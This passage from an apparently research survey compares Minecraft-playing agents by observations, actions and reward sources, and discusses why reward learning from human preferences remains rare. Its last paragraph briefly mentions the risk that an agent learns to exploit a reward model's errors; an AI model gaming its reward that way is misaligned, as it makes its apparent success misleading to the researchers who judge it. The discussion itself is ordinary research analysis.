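| VPT with reinforcement learning | Image | Keyboard and mouse | Items collected, probably read from the inventory | Probably not |
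| DreamerV3 | Image and inventory | Keys, camera and ready-made crafting; blocks break faster | Points for twelve items | No |
| Dreamer 4 | Image | Keyboard and mouse | Reward predictor trained on logged game events | Probably not |
| GROW | Image | Keyboard and mouse | Checker that reads inventory changes and deaths | No |
| CrossHA | Image | Keys, movement commands and pointing | Match with players' actions, then success at the task | First stage yes, second unclear |
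| CaB | Image | Keyboard and mouse | Players' actions and labels for completion | Only if people supply the labels |

Researchers have largely adopted BASALT's conditions for play. Every agent in the table except DreamerV3 sees only the image, and most use an ordinary keyboard and mouse. Milani and colleagues' complaint about agents given full game state and simplified actions therefore applies much less to these agents, though it still applies to the tool-using language-model agents that read the loaded terrain.

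Between VPT in 2022 and GROW in 2026, agents became able to follow hundreds of instructions, but their reward in reinforcement learning still came mostly from items and events that the game can count. The main alternative is to compute the reward from images with a vision-language model, as MineCLIP and VLM-AR3L do.

The choice of tasks explains much of this. All eight of GROW's training tasks end with either a new item in the inventory or a dead monster, so a short program can check them without error. Such tasks suit researchers who want to compare training methods, because a faulty reward would make the results harder to interpret. But success on these tasks is little evidence for or against BASALT's claim that people can't easily write down what they want, because the researchers chose tasks whose goals could already be written down.

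KAIROS's 2022 entry learned from people's comparisons of its attempts, but none of the agents in the table did. The table covers only a selection of agents, so other researchers may have trained Minecraft agents on human preferences.

One obstacle is the time people would need to judge the agent's behaviour. VPT's reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, too many for people to watch. A team would have to collect judgements on a small sample, train a reward model on them and keep checking that the agent hadn't learned to exploit the model's errors. BEDD's judgements could be a starting point, but most of the agents they cover are weak. They include few good waterfalls or houses apart from those made by the two human experts and GoUp, so a reward model trained on them might be least reliable just when an agent was becoming good at the task.
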